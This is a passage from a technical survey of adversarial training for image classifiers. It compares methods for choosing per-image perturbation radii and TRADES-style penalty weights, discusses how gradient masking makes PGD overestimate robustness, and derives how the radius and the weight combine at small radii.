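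Ding and colleagues' max-margin training estimates each image's margin and uses it as the radius. It runs PGD with an initial radius, then searches by bisection along the direction found until it reaches the decision boundary. Training lowers the loss at that boundary point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. Images that the network already misclassifies get only the ordinary loss, and images whose margin exceeds a cap, d_max, are excluded from the adversarial term. With a cap of 12, the ambiguous image would train at radius 3 and the clear one would train only on its clean version. Raising the cap to 20 would let the clear image train at radius 14.

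Ding and colleagues found that some images kept margins close to zero throughout training at a fixed radius. In an ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, 37.8% of sampled training images had margins below 0.05 after fixed-radius training, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. In the ℓ∞ setting, max-margin training with a cap of 32 gave 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy at radius 8, close to the results of training at a fixed radius of 8. The benefit was larger at a test radius of 16, where robust accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 12.3% for fixed-radius training. This makes max-margin training more attractive when the real attack's size is unknown.

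Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, measure how far an attack has pushed an image into the wrong class. They add a second classifier that uses the main network's features but learns only from clean images, so that it reflects the boundary for ordinary data. For each attacked image, sᵢ is the highest class probability this classifier gives minus the probability it gives the correct class. The next radius is

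$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \min\{\varepsilon_{\max},\;(\rho/s_i)\,\varepsilon_i\}$$

where ρ is the tolerated overshoot. If the second classifier still recognises the clear image after an attack at 8, that image stays at the cap of 8. If it prefers a wrong class for the ambiguous image by 0.6, then ρ = 0.2 cuts the radius from 8 to 2.7. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.3% and AutoAttack accuracy from 43.7% to 44.3%. The gain in robustness is hard to interpret because the baseline was weak: other researchers obtained 48.0% from standard adversarial training on the same architecture.

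Those researchers are Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*. Their method needs no search. It takes the correct class's probability on the clean image, subtracts the highest probability of any other class, and puts the difference dᵢ into

$$\varepsilon_i = 8\,e^{\alpha d_i}$$

With α = 0.58, the clear image has dᵢ = 0.85 and gets a radius of 13.1, while the ambiguous one has dᵢ = 0.05 and gets 8.2. The ambiguous image is therefore trained with a radius that extends well past its own boundary, whereas the other three methods would reduce its radius to about 3. Fakorede and colleagues care more about attacking easy images harder than about sparing ambiguous ones. In a linear approximation, a perturbation raises the loss by ε times the size of the gradient, and they argue that confidently classified images have small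 gradients and so need a larger ε to be useful in training.

On a wide residual network, their method raised clean accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.9% to 54.2%. In their tests on the same architecture, max-margin training was slightly more accurate than standard adversarial training against 20-step PGD (57.1% versus 56.1%) but much less accurate against AutoAttack (44.5%).

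### A second network that chooses the attack

In LAS-AT, Jia and colleagues train a second network, the strategy network, to choose the radius instead of setting it by a rule. The strategy network takes an image and outputs probabilities for radii from 3 to 15, step sizes from 1 to 6, and 3 to 15 PGD steps. They sample one combination, attack the image with it, and update the main network on the result. Choosing among discrete settings has no gradient, so they train the strategy network with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring combinations more likely.

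The score has three parts. The first is the main network's loss on the attacked image, so stronger attacks score higher. The second, weighted by α = 2, measures how well the main network would perform against a reference PGD attack at radius 8 after one update on that image. The third, weighted by β = 4, measures how well the updated network would perform on clean images. The strategy network's radii spanned the whole range early in training and were mostly large later. In effect, it learned a rising schedule that can differ between images.

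On a wide residual network, clean accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.2% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 53.6%. Much of the benefit may come from the varied attacks rather than the three-part score. On a ResNet-18, accuracy against ten-step PGD was 53.2% with standard training, 53.9% when the score contained only the loss on the attacked image, and 54.3% with all three parts. The method also adds a setting, k, and a larger k speeds up training by updating the strategy network less often relative to the main network. Training took 1,378 minutes at k = 1 and 365 at the chosen k = 40, compared with 261 for standard training.

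### Do these methods remove a hyperparameter?

Most of these methods still require choosing a radius. Instance-adaptive training uses the usual radius of 8 during warm-up, the method of Yang and Xu uses it as a cap, vulnerability-aware budgets use it as a multiplier, and LAS-AT uses it for the reference attack. Max-margin training does not use it but needs a cap. For a user, the important question is whether the replacement is easier to set.

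| Setting varied | Values | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 8 | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, for comparison | 8, 16, 24 | 85.1%, 68.9%, 10.9% | 46.5%, 46.1%, 10.3% | PGD, direct and transferred | Ding and colleagues |
| Max-margin cap | 12, 20, 32 | 88.6%, 86.6%, 84.4% | 43.4%, 46.9%, 47.2% | PGD, direct and transferred | Ding and colleagues |
| Data-adaptive cap | 8, 10 | 88.3%, 86.9% | 48.9%, 51.7% | 20-step PGD | Yang and Xu |
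| Vulnerability-aware α, standard training | 0.1, 0.58, 1.2 | 88.9%, 86.8%, 83.8% | 51.7%, 54.2%, 53.5% | AutoAttack | Fakorede and colleagues |
| Vulnerability-aware α, TRADES | 0.1, 0.42, 0.85 | 86.8%, 86.1%, 84.4% | 53.8%, 54.4%, 54.1% | AutoAttack | Fakorede and colleagues |
| LAS-AT weights α and β | Nine pairs from 2 to 8 | 81.6% to 82.3% | 49.3% to 49.9% | AutoAttack | Jia and colleagues |

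Training is much less sensitive to the max-margin cap than to a fixed radius. It still works with a cap of 32, far beyond the margin the network can achieve, because each image's radius follows its actual margin. But raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and increased robust accuracy by 3.8 points, so choosing a cap still requires deciding which matters more.

LAS-AT looks insensitive to its weights, but they may not be the settings that matter. Jia and colleagues also varied the reference attack's type and number of steps, which changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The reference attack's radius seems more likely to affect the result, because it defines the robustness that raises the score.

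Yang and Xu searched fifteen combinations of ρ and τ, a setting that smooths the probabilities. The best ρ for clean accuracy was not the best for robustness, so they raised ρ during training, from 0.05 to 0.2 at epoch 75 and to 0.3 at epoch 90. Their method was meant to adapt the radius, but they still set this schedule by hand. Instance-adaptive training similarly depends on its warm-up. Removing the warm-up raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered its accuracy against 1,000-step PGD from 41.2% to 38.1%. For ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues also changed the step to 4 and the warm-up to 30 epochs at radius 16, and added a minimum radius of 4.

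Vulnerability-aware training seems to get its clean accuracy from a warm-up at a smaller radius and its robustness from the per-image radii that follow. At α = 0.1, every radius lies between 7.2 and 8.8, so the radius hardly differs between images. Clean accuracy was still 88.9%, 2.7 points above standard training, with almost the same AutoAttack accuracy. The likely reason is that Fakorede and colleagues train the first 80 of 110 epochs at radius 4. When they dropped this warm-up and kept α = 0.58, clean accuracy fell to 84.4%, below standard training, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 53.9%.

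It is less clear whether the radii need to differ between images. Raising α also raises the average radius, because most training images have positive dᵢ. In a second version of the method, which measures how far the other classes' probabilities lie from that of the correct class, every image got a radius above 8, and AutoAttack accuracy was almost identical at 54.1%. A control with one larger radius for all images after the warm-up would help show whether the gain comes from varying the radius or from raising its average. Fakorede and colleagues also used a different α for nearly every combination of dataset and training method, from 0.15 to 0.7, so a value tuned for one combination may not suit another. If a model is already trained at a fixed radius, a long warm-up at half that radius looks like the easier change to try first, although the evidence for it comes from one architecture on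 CIFAR-10.

Varying the radius appears to help when methods are tested against the same attack. Jia and colleagues and Fakorede and colleagues both report that AWP, the weight-perturbation method, reached 53.9% accuracy against AutoAttack on a wide residual network. Adding LAS-AT raised this to 55.5%, and adding vulnerability-aware radii raised it to 56.0%. Clean accuracy rose by about two points in both cases. By contrast, fixing AWP's training radius at 15 lowered both clean and robust accuracy on a ResNet-18.

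The choice of attack is critical when tuning the replacement settings. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compared methods that add a weighted margin term to the ordinary loss, using VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. One version starts with ordinary training, estimates each margin from the gradient at the clean image, and penalises small margins exponentially. Raising its penalty weight λ from 25 to 1,000 increased accuracy against APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD, from 26.8% to 49.3%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 0% to 0.1%.

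DyART is a more elaborate method that searches for the boundary and computes more accurately how it moves with the weights. It reached 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 72.8% clean accuracy. It requires choosing a target margin, a penalty weight, two smoothing constants and a period of ordinary training. If Brooks and colleagues had relied on APGD-CE alone, they would have preferred the simpler method, whose network had almost no robustness.

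## What does the penalty weight do, and how is it chosen?

Once the radius is chosen, the penalty weight λ sets how much ordinary performance to give up for robustness within it. TRADES is the best-studied method with such a weight, and researchers still use its 2019 default of 6.

### An exchange rate between two losses

With the weight as a multiplier, TRADES minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

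Here f(x) is the network's class probabilities, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives both images the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The first term pulls each prediction towards its label. The second pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and it is exactly zero for a network that gives every image the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the example with alternating strips, the solution therefore tends to the constant classifier as λ grows and to the accurate but fragile one as λ goes to 0.

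Between these extremes, λ works as an exchange rate between cross-entropy and divergence. At a minimum of the total loss, a small parameter change that lowers the divergence must raise the cross-entropy by λ times as much, because otherwise the parameters could be adjusted to lower the total loss. With λ = 6, a change that removes one unit of divergence lowers the total loss if it adds less than 6 units of cross-entropy. The rate applies to losses and not to accuracies, so the same λ can reduce accuracy substantially on one dataset and barely at all on another.

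Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at radius 0.031, and on MNIST with a small convolutional network at radius 0.1. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD and the MNIST networks with 40.

| λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
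| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 0.6 | 87.5% | 43.4% | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| 0.8 | 87.1% | 44.2% | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On MNIST the weight hardly matters for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy takes away much more clean accuracy as the weight rises. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6.0 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5.3, and the step from 4 to 5 accounts for only 0.4 points of that increase and 1.2 of that reduction. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as not very sensitive to the weight and recommend values from 1 to 10. That seems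 fair if it means that training works throughout the range, but the choice matters to a user who cares about five points of clean accuracy.

### Where the default of 6 comes from

This sweep stops at 5, and Zhang and colleagues do not derive the value 6. It probably became the default because of its result on a wide residual network, where it reached 56.6% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 49.1% and 88.6% for a weight of 1. The larger weight gained 7.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy, a much better trade-off than the ResNet-18 showed between 1 and 5. A larger network may tolerate a larger weight, though this compares only two values on each architecture.

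The same experiments show that a weak attack can reverse the ranking. The network trained with a weight of 1 did nearly three points better against each of two older attacks, C&W and L-BFGS. Both attacks left accuracy within five points of its clean value, so these scores mostly reflect clean accuracy.

Later researchers have largely kept the original TRADES weight of 6. Teymourian and colleagues use it in all their TRADES runs, following the original recommendation for CIFAR-10, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses it for both TRADES and a related method, MART. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of architectures and training strategies, instead sets the weight to 1, on the grounds that plain adversarial training has no weight to tune and tuning one for TRADES would give it an unfair advantage. This equalises the tuning effort,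 but it also puts TRADES at the end of the range that favours clean accuracy, so comparing robust accuracy alone will make the method look weaker than it is.

### The same number means different things in MART, HAT and ARoW

Several successors to TRADES keep its KL divergence but change other parts of the loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) compares three of them, including its own method, ARoW. In the formulas below, x′ is the perturbed version of image x, KL is the divergence between the network's predictions on x and x′, and p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

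| Method | Main loss | Weighted term | λ on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Cross-entropy on x | λ · KL | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| HAT | Cross-entropy on x | λ · KL, plus a helper term with its own weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| MART | Margin loss on x′ | λ · KL · (1 − p(y\|x)) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ARoW | Smoothed cross-entropy on x | 2λ · KL · (1 − p(y\|x′)) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

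HAT adds a helper example that lies twice as far from the image as x′, in the same direction. Its label is the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts for x′. The helper is meant to stop the boundary from moving further out than necessary. The extra term has a weight between 0.15 and 0.5 in these experiments.

In ARoW, the weight on each image increases as the probability of its correct class under attack falls. At λ = 3, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 under attack has an effective weight of 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the probability falls to 0.1, the effective weight is 5.4. The maximum is 6, the TRADES default, and most images stay well below it. MART instead uses the correct class's probability on the clean image, so at λ = 5 an image with p = 0.9 has a weight of only 0.5. MART also has no clean loss, so its λ doesn't set the balance between clean and adversarial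 classification loss as it does in TRADES. Using 6 for both methods therefore doesn't make their penalties equally strong.

Raising λ trades clean accuracy for robustness, whereas a better loss should improve the whole trade-off curve. A single run of each method at its default λ can't separate these effects, so Yang and colleagues varied λ for each method on a wide residual network. ARoW's curve lay above those of TRADES and HAT throughout. On a ResNet-18, TRADES at its default λ reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 49.6% against AutoAttack. At λ = 2.5, ARoW had the same AutoAttack accuracy with 85.3% clean accuracy, and at λ = 5 it had nearly the same clean accuracy as TRADES with 51.3% against AutoAttack. Part of ARoW's advantage comes from label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, but on the wide network ARoW stayed ahead of TRADES even when only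 TRADES used smoothing.

Most of the weights in the table stay between 3 and 6 across datasets, but weights for other losses may vary more. *RegMix* (2025) describes a single-step method with three loss weights, set to 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10 and to 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 weights would therefore be at least 24 times too small for CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, the weights are 200, 100 and 100.

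### Low weights can fake robustness

Tuning λ requires a reliable measure of robustness, and the usual one, accuracy against PGD, can overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with λ = 3. One run had 53.6% clean accuracy, 24.4% against ten-step PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack. Another run, which differed only in its random seed, had 55.9% clean accuracy and 28.7% against PGD, but only 10.4% against AutoAttack.

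The second network has gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist near its inputs but following the gradients no longer finds them. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that searches at random without using gradients, cut accuracy to 12.2%, while a gradient attack with far more information cut it only to 28.7%. Li and colleagues call a run unstable when PGD accuracy exceeds Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. They did ten runs on CIFAR-100 for each combination of weight, batch size (the number of images per update) and learning rate (the size of each update), and counted the unstable ones.

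| λ | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A larger batch or a smaller learning rate prevented the failure at a penalty weight of λ = 3, but none of the fixes tried worked at λ = 1. The number of classes also matters. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at λ = 1, and none were at 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, two of three runs failed at λ = 1 and all three failed at 3.

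The effect on tuning is worst when the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does. In that setting on CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy was 28.8% at λ = 1, 28.5% at 3 and 29.4% at 6, while clean accuracy was 62.7%, 58.6% and 55.7%. A user going by these figures would choose λ = 1, which has seven points more clean accuracy than λ = 6 and only 0.6 points less PGD accuracy. But AutoAttack accuracy was only 4.8% at λ = 1, compared with 22.9% at 3 and 24.4% at 6.

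A network trained with TRADES can defeat a ten-step attack without being robust. The attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predictions, and training then reduces that change. Training can do this either by making the predictions stable around the image or by making harmful perturbations hard to find. Li and colleagues observed that in unstable periods, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the perturbations are harmful. The gradient of the divergence term also spiked while that of the cross-entropy stayed steady. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that it happens with ten attack steps instead of one.

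Some runs recovered by themselves after one unusually large update, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. After each epoch, they use the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the attack could have raised the loss. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they reject that checkpoint and add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had failed, AutoAttack accuracy rose from an average of 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in stable runs. This method requires choosing a threshold, so raising λ or enlarging the batch seems simpler where the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

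These results also cast some doubt on the rows with the lowest weights in the original CIFAR-10 sweep, for which Zhang and colleagues used only PGD, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. Li and colleagues did not test weights below 1, so the size of any error at those weights is unknown.

PGD accuracy can be misleading for related methods too. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a regularisation term to TRADES and raises its weight from 1 to 5. PGD accuracy barely changed, while AutoAttack accuracy increased and then dipped slightly at 5. Yang and colleagues diagnose gradient masking in MART, whose wide network had 57.8% accuracy against PGD and 51.8% against AutoAttack. But its accuracy against Square Attack was 58.6%, so the test that Li and colleagues use for TRADES would not have detected the masking. The attacks that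 revealed it follow gradients of a different loss or search for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. A weight sweep therefore needs the full AutoAttack at every value, or at least at the few that look best.

### Raising the weight until training fails

A full grid multiplies the cost of training by the number of values. Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, use a shorter search. Their defence continues training an ordinary network with two penalties, one on how much its neurons react to random perturbations and one on how steeply its outputs change with the input. They set the weight of each penalty as follows:

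1. Measure the penalty on ten random batches with the ordinary network, and call the average R₀.
2. Start from λ₀ = log₂(C)/R₀, where C is the number of classes. The weighted penalty then equals the cross-entropy of random guessing, measured in bits.
3. Train for one epoch. If the training cross-entropy reaches that of random guessing, λ is too high. Otherwise, raise it, and continue by binary search within the same order of magnitude.

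With ten classes, random guessing gives a cross-entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so a penalty averaging 0.5 would give a starting weight of 3.32 / 0.5 ≈ 6.6. Most software reports cross-entropy in natural logarithms, which makes the threshold ln 10 = 2.30, and mixing the two units would invalidate the test.

The starting value is useful because it adapts to the scale of the penalty, which is what makes weights like those of *RegMix* hard to transfer. The stopping test is much cruder. Fidel and colleagues want the largest weight that doesn't harm accuracy, but a network can lose a lot of accuracy before it is reduced to guessing. In the TRADES sweep on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy had fallen by almost ten points at λ = 5, but the network was still far from guessing. The search therefore finds an upper limit, and the useful values lie somewhere below it.

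### Fixing a ratio between gradients

A weight can also change during training so that the two terms keep a constant relative strength. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, do this for weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters w. It is a different penalty from the robust term in TRADES, but it strongly affects how well robustness carries over to new images. With learning rate η and loss gradient ∇, an ordinary step is

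$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(\nabla_t+\lambda_{\mathrm{wd}}\,w_t)$$

The loss pulls on the parameters with strength ‖∇‖ and the penalty with strength λ_wd‖w‖. Adaptive weight decay fixes the ratio r of the second to the first, which gives a new λ_wd at every step, and then smooths it:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{r\,\|\nabla_t\|}{\|w_t\|},\qquad \bar\lambda_t=0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1}+0.9\,\lambda_t$$

Suppose that r = 0.022, the parameters have norm 35 and the loss gradient has norm 1.4. Then λ = 0.022 × 1.4/35 = 0.00088. If the gradient norm later halves to 0.7 and the parameter norm stays the same, the new value is 0.00044. With a previous average of 0.00088, the smoothed value is 0.1 × 0.00088 + 0.9 × 0.00044 = 0.00048. The penalty's gradient now has norm 0.017, compared with 0.7 for the loss gradient. Their ratio is 0.024, and further steps bring it back to 0.022. With a constant λ_wd of 0.00088, the ratio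 would have doubled to 0.044.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the best ratio with the best constant value for plain adversarial training at radius 8/255, searching up to twice as many constant values as ratios. On CIFAR-10, using the ratio raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1% and AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 50.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 22.5% to 27.2%.

The ratio also transfers better between datasets. Over six datasets, the best constant value ranged from 0.0000005 to 0.005, a factor of 10,000, while the best ratio stayed between 0.014 and 0.067, a factor of less than 5. The best ratio was 0.022 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gain of nearly five points from weight decay is comparable to what Zhang and colleagues gained by raising λ from 1 to 6, so comparing values of λ is risky under a poorly chosen weight decay. Yang and colleagues had to lower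 it for MART on the wide network because the method worked badly at the value they used elsewhere.

The same formula could set the TRADES weight, with λ equal to r times the cross-entropy gradient's norm divided by the divergence gradient's norm. Ghiasi and colleagues did not try this, and λ would grow without limit as the divergence gradient approached zero. The user would also still have to choose r, and with it the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses a simpler version for its own regularisation term on MNIST. It adjusts λ at every step from a base value of 0.01 so that the two loss terms have roughly the same size. Constant settings had improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%. However, loss terms of equal size can still influence training unequally, because a large term can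 have almost no gradient.

### Choosing the weight after training

In *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) train one network that takes the weight as an input, so a user can change the weight later without retraining. Their loss is (1 − w) × clean loss + w × adversarial loss, which corresponds to λ = w/(1 − w). Setting w = 0 gives ordinary training, w = 0.2 gives λ = 0.25, and w = 1 gives plain adversarial training.

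For every training image, the algorithm draws w from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, attacks the image, and applies the loss with that w. The network receives each value of w as a different random vector. Small additional networks convert this vector into a scale and a shift for each channel in every layer, so the same parameters can behave differently for different values of w.

This did not work well at first because the networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations by their mean and variance, and these statistics differ sharply between w = 0 and any other value. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, changing w between 0.1 and 1 had almost no effect, and robust accuracy stayed near 62%. Wang and colleagues fixed this by using two sets of normalisation layers, one for w = 0 and one for all other values. Changing w could then move a single network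 from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy. At weights not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, the network matched or beat networks trained separately for each value.

This is attractive when the required balance is unknown or changes over time. The user can measure the whole curve on validation data, set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, and choose the most robust setting that meets it. But Wang and colleagues tested only with PGD and two simpler gradient attacks. Their adversarial loss uses labels, unlike the divergence in TRADES, so the gradient masking seen in TRADES at low weights may not occur here. Ruling it out would require AutoAttack results along the curve.

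### Replacing the weight with a target

Recent work also tries to avoid a fixed weight. *ExGrad* (2026) leaves the loss unchanged and combines clean and adversarial gradients according to how candidate updates would affect the current adversarial margin. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate learners for the clean and robust objectives. *MemLoss* (2025), by contrast, keeps the TRADES weight and adds a second weighted term on recycled adversarial examples. At radius 12/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 76.3% with about the same robust accuracy.

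A more direct alternative is to state the requirement as a constraint. *Position* (2025) argues for this across deep learning in general. Applied to robust training, the user would minimise the clean loss subject to the robust loss staying below a level c, and the algorithm would adjust the weight after each step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(L_{\text{robust}}-c)\}$$

With c = 1.5, a robust loss of 1.7 and a step size η_λ of 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. Once the robust loss drops below 1.5, λ falls. The step size still needs a value, but unlike a penalty weight, it doesn't change which problem training solves, only how well training solves it. In one experiment in *Position*, the constrained method reached 84% accuracy at the required level, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight that met the requirement. The constrained method added about 5% overhead per run in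 one setting and under 2% in another.

Those two settings were classification with constraints on predicted probabilities and training of sparse networks, so the figures may not hold for adversarial training, where two problems could arise. If no network can reach the level c at the chosen radius, λ keeps growing and clean accuracy collapses. The algorithm also measures robust loss only with its own attack, so a network with masked gradients would appear to meet the constraint, and λ would fall into the range where Li and colleagues found masking most common.

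## When can the radius and the weight be merged into one number?

When the radius ε is small, it and the weight λ affect training only through a single combination, so a user can fix one and tune the other. Searching over both would be largely redundant, and five values of each would take 25 training runs. The form of the combination depends on how fast the robust term grows as the perturbed input moves away from the clean one.

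### Why VAT's penalty grows with the square of the radius

VAT penalises the divergence between the network's predictions on an image and on a perturbed copy:

$$D(\delta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the divergence is zero. It is never negative, so this is its minimum, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. The constant and linear terms of the Taylor expansion therefore vanish, which leaves the quadratic term:

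$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. It describes how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. The steepest curvature equals the top eigenvalue of H, written λ₁ (the subscript distinguishes it from the penalty weight λ), and the matching eigenvector gives its direction. Miyato and colleagues limit δ to an ℓ2 length of ε, so the worst perturbation goes the full distance ε along that eigenvector:

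$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$$

Multiplying by the weight and averaging over images gives the whole objective:

$$\text{clean loss}+\tfrac12\,\lambda\varepsilon^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda_1(x)\big]$$

The weight λ and the radius ε appear only as the product λε². If λ₁ = 0.1, a weight of 1 at ε = 2 gives a penalty of 1 × ½ × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2, and a weight of 4 at ε = 1 gives 4 × ½ × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The two penalties are equal for every value of λ₁, so to this order each image's penalty is the same under both pairs, and they define the same training problem.

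A small model shows how accurate this is. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, the first paper on VAT, worked out the penalty for logistic regression, which turns a score w·x + b into a probability p. There λ₁ = p(1 − p)‖w‖². With a score of 2 and ‖w‖ = 1, p is 0.88 and λ₁ is 0.105, close to the value in the example. The quadratic formula then gives 0.21 for both settings. The exact penalties are 0.33 for a weight of 1 at ε = 2 and 0.27 for a weight of 4 at ε = 1. The exchange is therefore already off by about a fifth at these radii, and the formula underestimates both penalties. (For linear regression with Gaussian noise the quadratic formula is exact at every radius.)

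VAT also needs its own search method because the gradient vanishes at the clean image, so a single gradient step from there has no direction to follow. VAT instead starts from a random direction d, moves a tiny distance ξ = 10⁻⁶ along it, and takes the gradient there, which is approximately ξHd. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the top eigenvector, so rescaling the result to unit length and repeating the process, called power iteration, turns d towards the worst direction. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.2% with one iteration and 14.3% with four. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the top eigenvalue was much larger than the second in their experiments, but warn that other datasets and models may need more iterations.

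### Why TRADES behaves the same way

TRADES penalises the same divergence, so its gradient also vanishes at the clean image, and its attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image. TRADES normally uses an ℓ∞ radius. The largest value of δᵀHδ within an ℓ∞ ball is still proportional to ε², because doubling every entry of δ quadruples δᵀHδ, but the constant is no longer the top eigenvalue of H. At small radii, the TRADES penalty therefore depends on λ and ε only through the product λε², whichever norm is used.

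By this rule, the default weight of 6 at 8/255 corresponds to 24 at 4/255 and to 1.5 at 16/255. These conversions are only starting points, since 8/255 may be too large for the quadratic approximation. Li and colleagues also found masked gradients most often at low TRADES weights, so lowering the weight to make up for a larger radius could cause gradient masking, which the expansion doesn't account for.

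### A loss on the labels grows in proportion to the radius

The classification loss in ordinary adversarial training is rarely at a minimum at the clean image, because a small change to the image can nearly always make the correct label a little less likely. Its input gradient g is therefore not zero, and the linear term dominates:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

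Here ‖g‖\* is the dual norm, the largest first-order increase in loss that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. It is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 radius and the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, for an ℓ∞ radius. With g = (0.3, −0.4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 adversary moves along g and raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An ℓ∞ adversary changes each coordinate by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) states the same expansion with a remainder that shrinks faster than the radius, and interprets the extra term as regularisation of the gradient.

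With a weight λ on the adversarial loss, the extra penalty is λε‖g‖\*. Halving the radius now calls for doubling the weight, where VAT would need four times the weight. There is a complication, because the adversarial loss also contains the clean loss. Adding the two gives

$$L+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\approx(1+\lambda)\,L+\lambda\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Dividing the loss by 1 + λ doesn't move its minimum, so the strength of the gradient penalty relative to the clean loss is λε/(1 + λ), which never exceeds ε. It equals ε/2 at λ = 1 and 0.8ε at λ = 4. Raising the weight from 1 to infinity, which turns the method into plain adversarial training, only doubles the effective strength. A much stronger penalty than this requires a larger radius.

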